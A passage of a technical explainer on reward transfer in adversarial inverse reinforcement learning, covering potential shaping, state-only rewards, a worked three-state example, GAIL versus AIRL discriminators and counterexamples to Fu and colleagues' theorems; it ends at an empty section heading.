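# Reward transfer in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: the state-only reward, the shifting maze and the disabled ant

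## Why can a reward learned in one environment mislead in another?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, from examples of good behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They claimed that the learned reward would still produce good behaviour after the environment had changed, so that a new agent could train on it from scratch. They supported this with a theorem about rewards that depend only on the current state, and with simulated tests. In one test the wall of a maze moves, and in another a four-legged "ant" loses the use of two legs. Explaining why a learned reward can fail in a changed environment requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

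### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that acts) to collect as much reward as it can. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual simplified setting, in which the agent sees the full state s of its environment and picks an action a, and the environment then moves to a next state s′. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state. A reward function r scores every step, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ as much as a reward now. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

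The value V(s) of a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on if it follows a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the left path at a fork is worth 10 and the right path 7. Under a policy that always goes left, the fork has a value of 10, and turning right has an advantage of −3.

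An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state, and its Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation

Q*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′ and E averages over the next states that the dynamics allow. That average is where the dynamics enter. The same reward function therefore leads to different optimal behaviour in different environments, which is what one wants from it.

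Human demonstrators do not choose the best action every time, and AIRL, like much of the work around it, assumes a softer kind of optimality. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, add a bonus to each step's reward: a weight α times the entropy of the policy in that state, a quantity that is large when the agent spreads its choices and zero when it always does the same thing. With a finite set of actions, the best policy under this objective is

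π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α ), with V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a′) / α ).

Q and V are now the "soft" versions, which include future entropy bonuses. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value divided by α. With α = 1, as in Fu and colleagues, an action whose Q is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. As α approaches zero, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum.

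### What demonstrations leave open

Suppose nobody has written down the reward, and we have only an expert's trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to them by supervised learning. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that a small error takes the cloned agent into situations unlike those in the data, where errors compound, so cloning tends to succeed only with a great many demonstrations. Their own method, GAIL, also produces a policy, which it trains by practice in the environment against a classifier. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) produces a reward, and getting behaviour from it requires running ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. Ho and Ermon asked why one should learn a reward first if the goal is imitation.

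The best reason to learn a reward, rather than just imitate the demonstrations, is that the environment may change. According to *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), imitation can be enough in the source environment, where the demonstrations come from, but a learned reward is crucial in a target environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor. For example, a policy of turning left at the wall is useless once the gap is on the right, while a reward for reaching the goal is still useful.

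A reward learned in one environment can mislead in another because demonstrations do not uniquely determine the reward. Under ordinary optimality, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. Soft optimality rules out this case, because a soft-optimal agent with nothing to gain acts as randomly as it can, but many other rewards still fit the same demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

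In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards share a soft-optimal policy. An observer who knows that policy perfectly can determine the reward only up to potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes how reward is distributed among next states while keeping the average for each state and action the same, and it includes arbitrary changes on transitions that cannot happen. In the source environment, neither kind of change affects the soft-optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) add in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in practice, rewards which fit the same demonstrations may differ in states the expert never visited.

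### Potential shaping

Programmers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, and these can backfire. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions are safe. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on their paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that should ride to a goal. The bicycle receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and a designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 on every lap of a small circle and has no reason to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this behaviour in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

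The remedy is to charge for the way back what one pays for the way out. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted change in potential at every step:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any function Φ. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next. When γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the additions therefore sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no choice of actions can change that amount. The optimal Q-function becomes Q̂*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount and their ranking is unchanged. The soft-optimal policy is also unchanged, because it depends only on Q − V, and Q and V shift by the same amount.

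Conversely, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment. Under soft optimality, scaling also changes the policy, because a larger reward makes the agent less random. Fu and colleagues conclude that an IRL algorithm that sees only optimal behaviour cannot in general tell a reward from its shaped versions unless the kind of reward it may learn is restricted. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the same characterisation to very general state and action spaces, with a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics.

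"Fixed dynamics" is the phrase to watch.

### A world of three states

Fu and colleagues give an example in their appendix, as part of a proof about state-only rewards. An agent starts in state S. Action a takes it to state A, action b takes it to state B, and the only move from A or B leads back to S. The true reward depends only on the state and is 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B. With γ = 1, the best plan is to take a, return to S and repeat, which earns 1 per cycle.

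With the potentials Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1, the formula gives a reward of 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 for taking a in S and 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 for taking b. Leaving A earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and leaving B earns −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The agent now earns its reward for the actions that lead to A and B instead of for the states themselves. An agent that trains on this shaped reward in the same environment still learns to take a, and its demonstrations would look identical.

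Then the environment changes so that a leads to B and b leads to A. If the learned reward is a table of states and actions, it still assigns +1 to taking a in S. The agent therefore takes a, lands in B, and loses 1 of true reward on every cycle.

The same shaped reward can also be recorded as +1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B, whichever action led there. Before the change, this reward is indistinguishable from the table of actions. After it, action a brings the agent to B and earns −1, while action b brings it to A and earns +1, so the agent correctly switches to b. The total per cycle is as follows.

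| Reward | Source: always a | Source: always b | Target: always a | Target: always b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward on the state | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Shaped reward on state and action | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Shaped reward on the next state | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

With γ = 1 and an endless loop, the totals are infinite. In the undiscounted case, Klassen notes, the theorem requires every policy to eventually reach a final state where no more reward is available, and the loop has no such state. But the example also works with discounting. With γ = 0.9, the same potentials give +0.9 for a, −0.9 for b and 0 on the way back. An agent that always takes a collects about 4.7 in true discounted reward in the source environment and about −4.7 after the swap.

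The table of actions also fails to transfer when the demonstrator is soft-optimal. At γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the Q-values of a and b in S differ by 1.8, so a soft-optimal demonstrator takes a about 86% of the time. After the swap, an agent with the table of actions still takes a about 86% of the time, while an agent with the true reward would take b about 86% of the time.

### Where the dynamics get into the reward

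The two shaped rewards differ in what they have absorbed. To record shaping as a function of state and action only, one has to work out in advance where each action leads. For deterministic dynamics, with T(s, a) now standing for the one state that action a leads to, Fu and colleagues write the result as

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

The reward contains the source environment's transition function T. When the target has a different T, the added terms no longer cancel along the new trajectories, leaving a bonus for actions that were good in the source environment. The same thing happens with random dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives the invariance as r + c − γPc, where c is any function of the state (it plays the part of −Φ) and P averages c over the next states.

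An extreme case is Φ = V*, the optimal value function. In a deterministic environment, the shaped reward is then the advantage of each action, so an agent can act well without planning by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. This is convenient in the source environment, but the reward is also close to a record of the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues found that a simple version of their method, with a classifier that judges single state-action pairs, learns exactly this reward.

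Shaping on the next state avoids this problem. Gleave and Toyer prove that r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives the same optimal policy as r under *all* dynamics, for both ordinary and soft optimality. Their proof adds Φ(s) to the shaped Q-function and shows that the sum satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r, whatever the dynamics. Fu and colleagues warn more broadly that some change of dynamics will break the equivalence for a shaped reward on (s, a, s′). However, the case they work through has rewards on state and action, and Gleave and Toyer's theorem rules out the break for a reward that keeps the shaping formula on every transition. The failure in the three-state world therefore comes from building the dynamics into the reward.

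Learning rewards on (s, a, s′) does not by itself solve the problem, because the demonstrations don't determine the reward for transitions that never occur in the source environment. Action a never leads to B there, so a reward of +1 for taking a and arriving in B fits the data as well as −1 does. The harmful table of action rewards also fits, since it is a reward on (s, a, s′) that ignores s′. Gleave and Toyer note this gap when they derive the shaping relation from equal policies, which they can do only for transitions that are possible in the source.

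Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward, any source and target dynamics, and any function L(s, a), some reward equivalent to the true one in the source has an average over next states of exactly L(s, a) in the target, at every state and action where the two dynamics differ. If the dynamics differ in enough places, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained where it matters, and whether it works depends on which of the equivalent rewards the learning algorithm happens to choose. The result requires rewards that may depend on the next state. Restricting the reward to state and action removes this freedom, but the learned reward then has the source dynamics built into it.

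Changing the discount factor also causes problems, even when the shaping depends on the next state. If the agent in the target environment discounts by γ′ but the learned reward contains γ, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Each step leaves a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′), a small bonus or penalty for visiting states of high potential.

Fu and colleagues make the reward depend only on the current state, which rules out both shaped rewards above. The alternative is to gather more evidence. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine it up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which dynamics to request demonstrations under, to limit how much expert data they need. In the three-state world, a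 few demonstrations after the swap would be enough, because an expert who now prefers b would contradict the table that rewards a.

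## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward, and why does GAIL not?

AIRL and GAIL both train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether behaviour came from the demonstrator or the learner, and both train the learner to produce behaviour that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. GAIL produces only a policy, but AIRL also produces a reward that a new agent can train on. AIRL can recover this reward because its classifier's formula includes the learner's action probability, which GAIL leaves out. That term comes from an older, statistical approach to IRL.

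### Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

Maximum-entropy IRL treats demonstrations as random draws from a distribution that depends on the reward, and looks for the reward that makes the observed draws most probable. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) is

p(τ) = exp( R(τ) ) / Z,

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory that the dynamics allow. Suppose there are three possible routes with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is about 11.1 and the model gives the routes probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the demonstrator took the first route nine times out of ten, raising its reward makes the demonstrations more likely.

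Gleave and Toyer show that, in general, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the gradient of the reward averaged over the demonstrations, minus the same average over the behaviour of an agent that is soft-optimal for the current reward. The second average takes a lot of computation because each change to the reward changes the soft-optimal agent, so the standard algorithm solves the whole planning problem again after every update.

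The trajectory formula also has a flaw when the environment is random. Fu and colleagues multiply the transition probabilities into the likelihood, and Gleave and Toyer show that this form describes a risk-seeking agent, one that will pursue a high enough reward however unlikely it is. In their example, the agent can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut that may end badly, and the formula makes it too likely to take the shortcut. The policy that AIRL trains does not have this flaw, because the transition probabilities cancel out of its objective and leave ordinary soft reinforcement learning.

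*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) starts from guided cost learning, which estimates Z from samples. It samples trajectories from a policy q and averages exp(R)/q over them, a technique called importance sampling. The estimate can be very noisy when q rarely produces a trajectory that contributes a lot to Z. Suppose a trajectory has exp(R) = 100 and q produces it once in 1,000 runs. It should add 100 to Z, but its term in the average is 100,000 on the rare run that produces it and zero on every other run.

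Guided cost learning therefore mixes the demonstrations into the samples. If demonstrators take that trajectory half the time, its weight falls to about 399 and it makes up a quarter of the pooled samples. The method also keeps training q to collect the current reward while staying as random as possible, so it produces a policy along with the reward.

### A classifier over whole trajectories

A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which produces samples, with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample is real data. If the real data have density p and the generator has density q, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q). An ordinary GAN has to learn this ratio from scratch because nobody can calculate q. A policy is different, since it gives the probability of each action it takes. Finn and colleagues put the known q into the formula and use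 the maximum-entropy model for p:

D(τ) = p_θ(τ) / ( p_θ(τ) + q(τ) ), with p_θ(τ) = exp( R(τ) ) / Z.

Only the reward and Z remain unknown. Finn and colleagues prove that the Z which minimises the classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, and that with this Z the loss has the same gradient as the likelihood. Training the generator against the discriminator amounts to maximising reward plus entropy. In their formula, the best discriminator sets p_θ equal to the demonstrators' density, whatever the current generator. This no longer holds in AIRL.

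Finn and colleagues offered only theory. Fu and colleagues implemented the idea as GAN-GCL and found that it worked poorly because estimates over whole trajectories have high variance. One reason is that small differences multiply. If the learner's action probabilities differ from the expert's by 1% at each of 1,000 steps, always in the same direction, the two trajectory densities differ by a factor of about 21,000, and the classifier's output is close to 0 or 1. A trajectory classifier also has few examples to learn from. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps give it 50 positive examples, but would give a single-step classifier 50,000.

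A score for a whole trajectory doesn't show which actions were good. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, note that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can't use such a score because they expect a reward at every step.

Fu and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary imitation in an unchanged environment, with 50 demonstrations per task. On the intact ant, GAN-GCL averaged 460.6 over five runs, against 1,238.6 for AIRL with a state-action reward, 1,358.7 for GAIL and 1,537.9 for the expert. On the half-cheetah, another simulated runner, GAN-GCL scored −670.7 and AIRL 1,839.8. GAN-GCL came close to the others only on the pendulum, the simplest task. Fu and colleagues concluded that a trajectory classifier overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal.

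### One step at a time

AIRL applies the same formula to a single state and action:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ).

Here f is a learned function, and π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's current policy gives to the action. The discriminator trains by logistic regression to output a high D on expert steps and a low D on the learner's steps. Since 1 − D = π / (exp f + π), the odds D/(1 − D) are exp f / π, and the policy's training signal is

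log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π.

Summed over a trajectory, this is the total of f plus the total of −log π, and the average of −log π is the entropy of the policy. The learner is therefore doing soft reinforcement learning with f as its reward and α = 1. (The background section of the AIRL paper prints the signal for trajectories with the sign reversed; the algorithm and the appendix have it the right way round.)

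Suppose the expert chooses action a 80% of the time and b 20% in some state, the learner does the opposite, and both reach the state equally often. The classification loss raises f in proportion to 1 − D for each expert example and lowers it in proportion to D for each learner example. When exp f = 0.8 for action a, D is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Over 100 visits each, the expert's upward contribution is 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the learner's downward contribution is 20 × 0.8 = 16, so they cancel. The learner's signal is ln 4, about 1.39, for a and −1.39 for b, so the learner shifts towards a.

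When the learner also chooses a 80% of the time, D is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5 and the signal is zero. But f is still ln 0.8 (about −0.22) for a and ln 0.2 (about −1.61) for b.

The same holds in general. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best classifier outputs D = 1/2 everywhere. This requires exp f = π_E, where π_E is the expert's policy, so f = log π_E. For a soft-optimal expert with α = 1, this is Q − V, the expert's soft advantage. An agent trained from scratch on this f in the source environment recovers the expert's policy, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1 and the soft value of every state under f is therefore log 1 = 0. The agent then chooses each action with probability exp f.

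*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the documentation of imitation's open-source implementation, requires the expert policy to be stochastic. The logarithm explains this requirement, because f would have to be −∞ for any action the expert never takes.

### What is left of GAIL's classifier

GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary classifier network with no π in its formula. Ho and Ermon designed it to train a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure directly, rather than to recover a reward. This measure is how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon had shown that running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the result is equivalent to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, describes GAIL's training loop, which alternates a gradient step on the classifier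 with a policy update that uses the classifier's output as a cost.

In the 80/20 state, the best GAIL classifier gives the same D as AIRL's, with D again high for the expert. But the two networks have to learn different things, because AIRL's formula supplies π, while GAIL's network must represent the entire log-odds.

| For action a | Learner takes a 20% of the time | Learner takes a 80% of the time |
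|---|---|---|
| Discriminator output D, both methods | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds stored in GAIL's network | 1.39 | 0 |
| f stored in AIRL's network | −0.22 | −0.22 |

GAIL's log-odds measure how the expert differs from the current learner, so they fall to zero when the learner matches the expert. Fu and colleagues note that the discriminator at its optimum outputs 0.5 for all states and actions, so it is useless as a reward. A new agent trained on it would receive the same reward whatever it did.

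Saving the classifier from earlier in training doesn't help much, because its scores suit only the learner at that point. If the 80/20 choice were a one-step task, a soft-optimal agent trained on GAIL's early log-odds of 1.39 and −1.39 would take action a 94% of the time, compared with the expert's 80%.

In practice no classifier settles at exactly 0.5, and *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a trained one could serve as a reward. The task was to spread evenly over a square room, starting from one corner, so a usable reward should rise with distance from that corner. The rewards learned by f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL both did. GAIL's discriminator showed a different pattern, which would not spread an agent evenly.

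### Splitting the advantage

So AIRL's f is still informative when training ends. But f is the advantage, which Fu and colleagues call a heavily *entangled* reward because its score for each action depends on what the best policy would do under the source dynamics. In the three-state world with γ = 0.9, f is −0.15 for a, −1.95 for b, and 0 for the forced moves back from A and B. After the swap, f therefore misleads a new agent, just as the table of action rewards did.

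Making f depend only on the state would not work on its own, because f has to equal log π_E, which differs between actions. Fu and colleagues instead build f from two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The h terms have the form of potential shaping. Actions from the same state can still receive different scores, but only through h(s′), because they lead to different next states. In a deterministic environment the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so f can match it if g is the true reward and h is the value function. Fu and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the dynamics, g and h must equal these functions up to constants.

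In the three-state world, one solution has g equal to the true reward (0, +1 and −1 for S, A and B) and h equal to the soft values (5.54, 5.99 and 3.99). An agent that trains on g alone after the swap takes b 86% of the time, as it should. This world doesn't meet Fu and colleagues' conditions, and other solutions shift g(S) relative to the rest, but g(A) is 2 higher than g(B) in all of them.

The formula also allows g to depend on the action. Fu and colleagues used that version for the imitation benchmarks, where transfer did not matter, but it lets g equal the whole advantage again.

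When the environment is random, the same action can lead to several next states. The value of f depends on which one occurs, through h(s′), but log π_E(a | s) does not. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Unless h is equal across the possible next states, a discriminator of this form cannot output exactly 1/2 on every transition, even when the learner's policy matches the expert's.

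### The training loop

The procedure starts with a set of expert trajectories, access to the source environment, and an initial policy and discriminator. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Run the current policy π in the source environment and record its transitions (s, a, s′).
2. Train the discriminator on expert and learner transitions. The loss is −log D on expert steps and −log(1 − D) on learner steps. Each example adjusts g(s), h(s) and h(s′) together, since all three enter f.
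3. Score the learner's transitions with log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.
4. Improve π on these scores with any policy optimisation method. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

AIRL improves the policy only a little in each round, so it avoids the full planning problem that maximum-entropy IRL solves after every reward update. In step 2, Fu and colleagues also included learner samples from the previous 20 rounds, because a reward trained only against the latest policy can lose the signal that guided earlier policies, which makes it hard to train a new policy on that reward from scratch.

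During AIRL training, the policy needs all of f, including h. For transfer, one keeps g, discards h and the policy, and trains a new policy on g in the target environment. The imitation library therefore provides one reward network for training and an unshaped version for testing. The training loop has changed little since 2017. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) uses the same discriminator, split between reward and value terms, and alternating updates.

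### Are the importance weights right?

Fu and colleagues justify AIRL by arguing that training the discriminator follows the gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood. That gradient requires an average over the behavior of a soft-optimal agent for the current f. The discriminator is trained only on expert and learner samples, so its gradient has to reweight them. Ni and colleagues object in their Appendix B that the weights are wrong, because AIRL's gradient multiplies exp f(s, a) by how often the current learner visits s, whereas the likelihood gradient requires the soft-optimal agent's visit frequencies.

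The two agree only if the learner's policy, the soft-optimal policy for f, exp f, and the estimated density of the demonstrations are all equal, which happens at the global optimum. Ni and colleagues conclude that AIRL is not equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL and may optimise a biased objective.

The appendix of the AIRL paper states the condition that the policy must already be optimal for f, but that isn't enough. In a one-step task with exp f = 0.8 and 0.4 for two actions, a soft-optimal agent takes the first action two thirds of the time, but AIRL's weights are computed as if that probability were 0.8. The weights are right only if f is also its own advantage function, which makes exp f sum to 1 over the actions. Gleave and Toyer reach the same condition and add that, although the two objectives match under it, this does not show that AIRL converges.

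Ni and colleagues make the same criticism of GAN-GCL, although Finn and colleagues call their estimate of Z unbiased. The weights in Finn and colleagues' proof use the current model in place of the demonstrators' density, while the samples come from the real demonstrators. The estimate is therefore unbiased only when the model is accurate, which it is not early in training.

Arenz and Neumann came closest to defending AIRL, slightly before this objection appeared. They pointed out that the gradients coincide only after convergence, and only if the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly, but they gave AIRL a different justification. With an ideal discriminator, f − log π is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's state-action density to the learner's, so the policy update reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between the two. Arenz and Neumann show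 that if the discriminator is optimal, AIRL improves a bound on this divergence every round, which guarantees progress even when the policy changes a lot between rounds.

Ni and colleagues deny that AIRL minimises this divergence, because f would then depend on the current policy and could not be a fixed reward. Arenz and Neumann accept that dependence, since they define each round's reward relative to the previous policy. They defend the claim that AIRL can match the expert, which is weaker than the claim that the f from any given round is the expert's reward.

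In the three-state world, this effect can put A 3.8 points above B instead of 2. Before the learner matches the expert, an ideal discriminator sets exp f to π_E multiplied by the ratio of the expert's to the learner's visits to the state. If the learner still picks a and b at random in S, it reaches A on 50% of its cycles, while the expert reaches A on 86%. The value of f for the forced move out of A is then ln(0.86/0.5), or 0.54, when it should be 0. For the forced move out of B, it is −1.26. Solving for g with these values gives the 3.8-point gap.

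An agent trained on this g after the swap would still choose correctly, 97% of the time instead of 86%, because the error happens to exaggerate a real preference. In general, stopping early adds a reward bonus for any state that the expert visits more often than the learner, whether or not the expert values that state.

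## Does a state-only reward stay correct under any dynamics?

A learned reward that depends only on the state stays correct under any dynamics if it differs from the true reward by a constant. The constant adds the same amount at every step whatever the agent does, so it gives no choice an advantage over another. The harder question is whether demonstrations from a single source environment force the learned reward into that form. Fu and colleagues give a theorem about state-only rewards in general (Theorem 5.1), a converse (5.2) and a theorem about AIRL itself (C.1). Theorem 5.1 holds in deterministic environments but fails in some random ones. The converse is false as stated, and C.1 assumes deterministic dynamics.

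Even adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long the task lasts. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, where the episode ends. A learned reward that is 2 higher everywhere gives +1 per step, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Fu and colleagues' proofs use Bellman equations without a final state, so they do not cover this case.

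### Disentangled rewards and linked states

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward r′ *disentangled*, with respect to a true reward r and a set of dynamics, if r′ and r have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. For soft-optimal agents, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when their Q-functions differ by some function u of the state alone:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − u(s).

Subtracting u(s) leaves the gaps between the actions' Q-values unchanged. An ordinary optimal agent takes the first action every time whether its Q-values are 10 and 7 or 10 and 0, although subtracting a function of the state can't turn one pair into the other. The theorems therefore need a soft-optimal expert, whose action frequencies reveal the size of each gap.

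They also need the source environment to meet the decomposability condition. Two states are *linked* if some state leads to each of them in one step with positive probability. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other.

The three-state world fails the condition. S leads to both A and B, which links them, but no state leads both to S and to another state. If the agent could also stay put in S, S would lead to all three states and the condition would hold. More generally, Fu and colleagues say that an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, satisfies the condition if the agent can also stay put in each state. They say their test environments satisfy it too.

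Cao and colleagues show how a state-only reward can fail when the dynamics change. In the three-state world with γ = 0.9, adding 5 to the reward in S and subtracting 5/0.9, about 5.56, from the rewards in A and B changes the rewards for S, A and B from 0, +1 and −1 to 5, −4.56 and −6.56. The expert's behaviour stays the same because the discounted loss one step later exactly cancels the extra 5 from each visit to S. In a target environment that lets the agent stay where it is, an agent maximising the altered reward stays in S and earns 0 under the original reward, whereas staying in A would earn 1 per step.

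### Why Theorem 5.1 works in deterministic environments

Theorem 5.1 applies when the true reward r(s) depends only on the state and the source environment satisfies the decomposability condition. Under these assumptions, if IRL finds a state-only reward r′(s) with the same soft-optimal policy as r in the source, then r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

The proof writes the soft Bellman equation for Q and subtracts u(s) from both sides. The value of each next state also falls by u(s′), so collecting terms gives

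r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s),

where E averages over the next states that the action can lead to. This is potential shaping again, averaged over outcomes. The average could differ from one action to another, because the action affects where the agent goes. But neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so E[u(s′)] must be the same for every action available in s.

In a deterministic environment each action leads to exactly one state, so u must take the same value at every state that s can lead to. Any two linked states then share a value of u, and under the decomposability condition u equals a constant c everywhere. The equation reduces to r′(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c, so the learned reward is the true one plus a constant. It will also work in a target environment with a different discount factor, since it contains no shaping terms that could fail to cancel.

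### When actions have random outcomes

When outcomes are random, the equation requires only that the average potential of the successor states of s be the same for every action, so individual successor states can have different potentials. Fu and colleagues overstate this in the middle step, where they conclude that all successor states of s must have the same potential whether or not the environment is deterministic.

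Cao and colleagues write that Fu and colleagues never state precisely what role the choice of actions plays in the condition, and that on some readings the condition is not sufficient. Their counterexample is an environment with a single action, where every transition is possible. All states are linked, but the agent has no choices, so watching it reveals nothing about its reward.

The same failure occurs when the agent has two actions to choose from. In an example constructed for illustration, the world has two states, X and Y, and two actions, a and b. In the source environment, each action leads from either state to X or Y with probability 1/2 each. X and Y are linked, so the decomposability condition holds. The true reward is 1 in X and 0 in Y.

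The expert's actions don't affect the next state, so a soft-optimal expert picks each action half the time. Every other state-only reward leads to the same behaviour, including one that is higher in Y. The table shows what a soft-optimal agent does with γ = 0.9 and α = 1 when the dynamics change so that a always leads to X and b always leads to Y.

| Reward in X | Reward in Y | Takes a in the source | Takes a in the target | True reward per step in the target |
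|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0 (true) | 50% | 71% | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 29% | 0.29 |
| 0 | 10 | 50% | about 0.01% | about 0 |

All four rewards satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 5.1, and three of them give the wrong policy after the change. In the third row, u is 1 in X and −1 in Y, so its average over the next states is zero for both actions and the equation from the proof holds.

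Randomness alone does not cause the failure. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which demonstrations from one environment determine a state-only reward up to a constant, assuming that some state-only reward fits them. The condition is that if a function of the state has the same average over next states for every action, in every state, then it must be constant. The last step of Fu and colleagues' proof requires this condition. In the two-state world, every function of the state has the same average for every action, so the condition fails and the demonstrations determine nothing about the reward.

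Cao and colleagues also give a version that is easier to check and repairs Fu and colleagues' result. If the environment is deterministic, or if the actions in every state have as many linearly independent transition distributions as there are possible next states, then the demonstrations determine the state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. In the two-state world there are two possible next states, but both actions have the same transition distribution, so the condition fails. If a led to X 90% of the time and b led to X 10% of the time, the distributions would be independent and the reward would be identified.

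A 51% chance against a 49% chance would also be enough in principle. The expert would then choose action a about 50.45% of the time, and an observer would need roughly 50,000 choices before the gap from 50% exceeded two standard errors. Cao and colleagues note more generally that recovering a reward means solving a system of linear equations, which can magnify small errors in the estimated policy even when it has a unique solution.

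### What AIRL itself recovers

Theorem C.1 asks whether AIRL finds the right state-only reward. It assumes a state-only true reward, deterministic dynamics, the decomposability condition and a discriminator with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). It also assumes that training has reached the optimal f, which nothing guarantees. In that case f equals the expert's advantage, which in a deterministic environment is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

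γ( h(s′) − V(s′) ) = ( r(s) − V(s) ) − ( g(s) − h(s) ).

The right side depends only on s, so h − V must be the same at every state that can follow s. Because of the links between states, h − V is then a constant c across the environment, and substituting h = V + c gives g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.99, if h is 100 too high everywhere, g is only 1 too high.

The argument about links also works for random dynamics, but its starting point fails there because f is only a single-sample estimate of the advantage. In the two-state world, the expert's log-probability is ln 0.5, about −0.69, for every action in every state. For f to equal that value on all four possible transitions, it must be the same whether the next state is X or Y, so h(X) = h(Y), and therefore g(X) = g(Y).

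At its optimum, AIRL therefore learns the flat reward in the second row of the table. This is reasonable when the expert's actions are indistinguishable from random choices, and it is better than learning the reversed reward. But a new agent trained on the flat reward in the target environment still acts at random.

### Can a safe reward depend on the next state?

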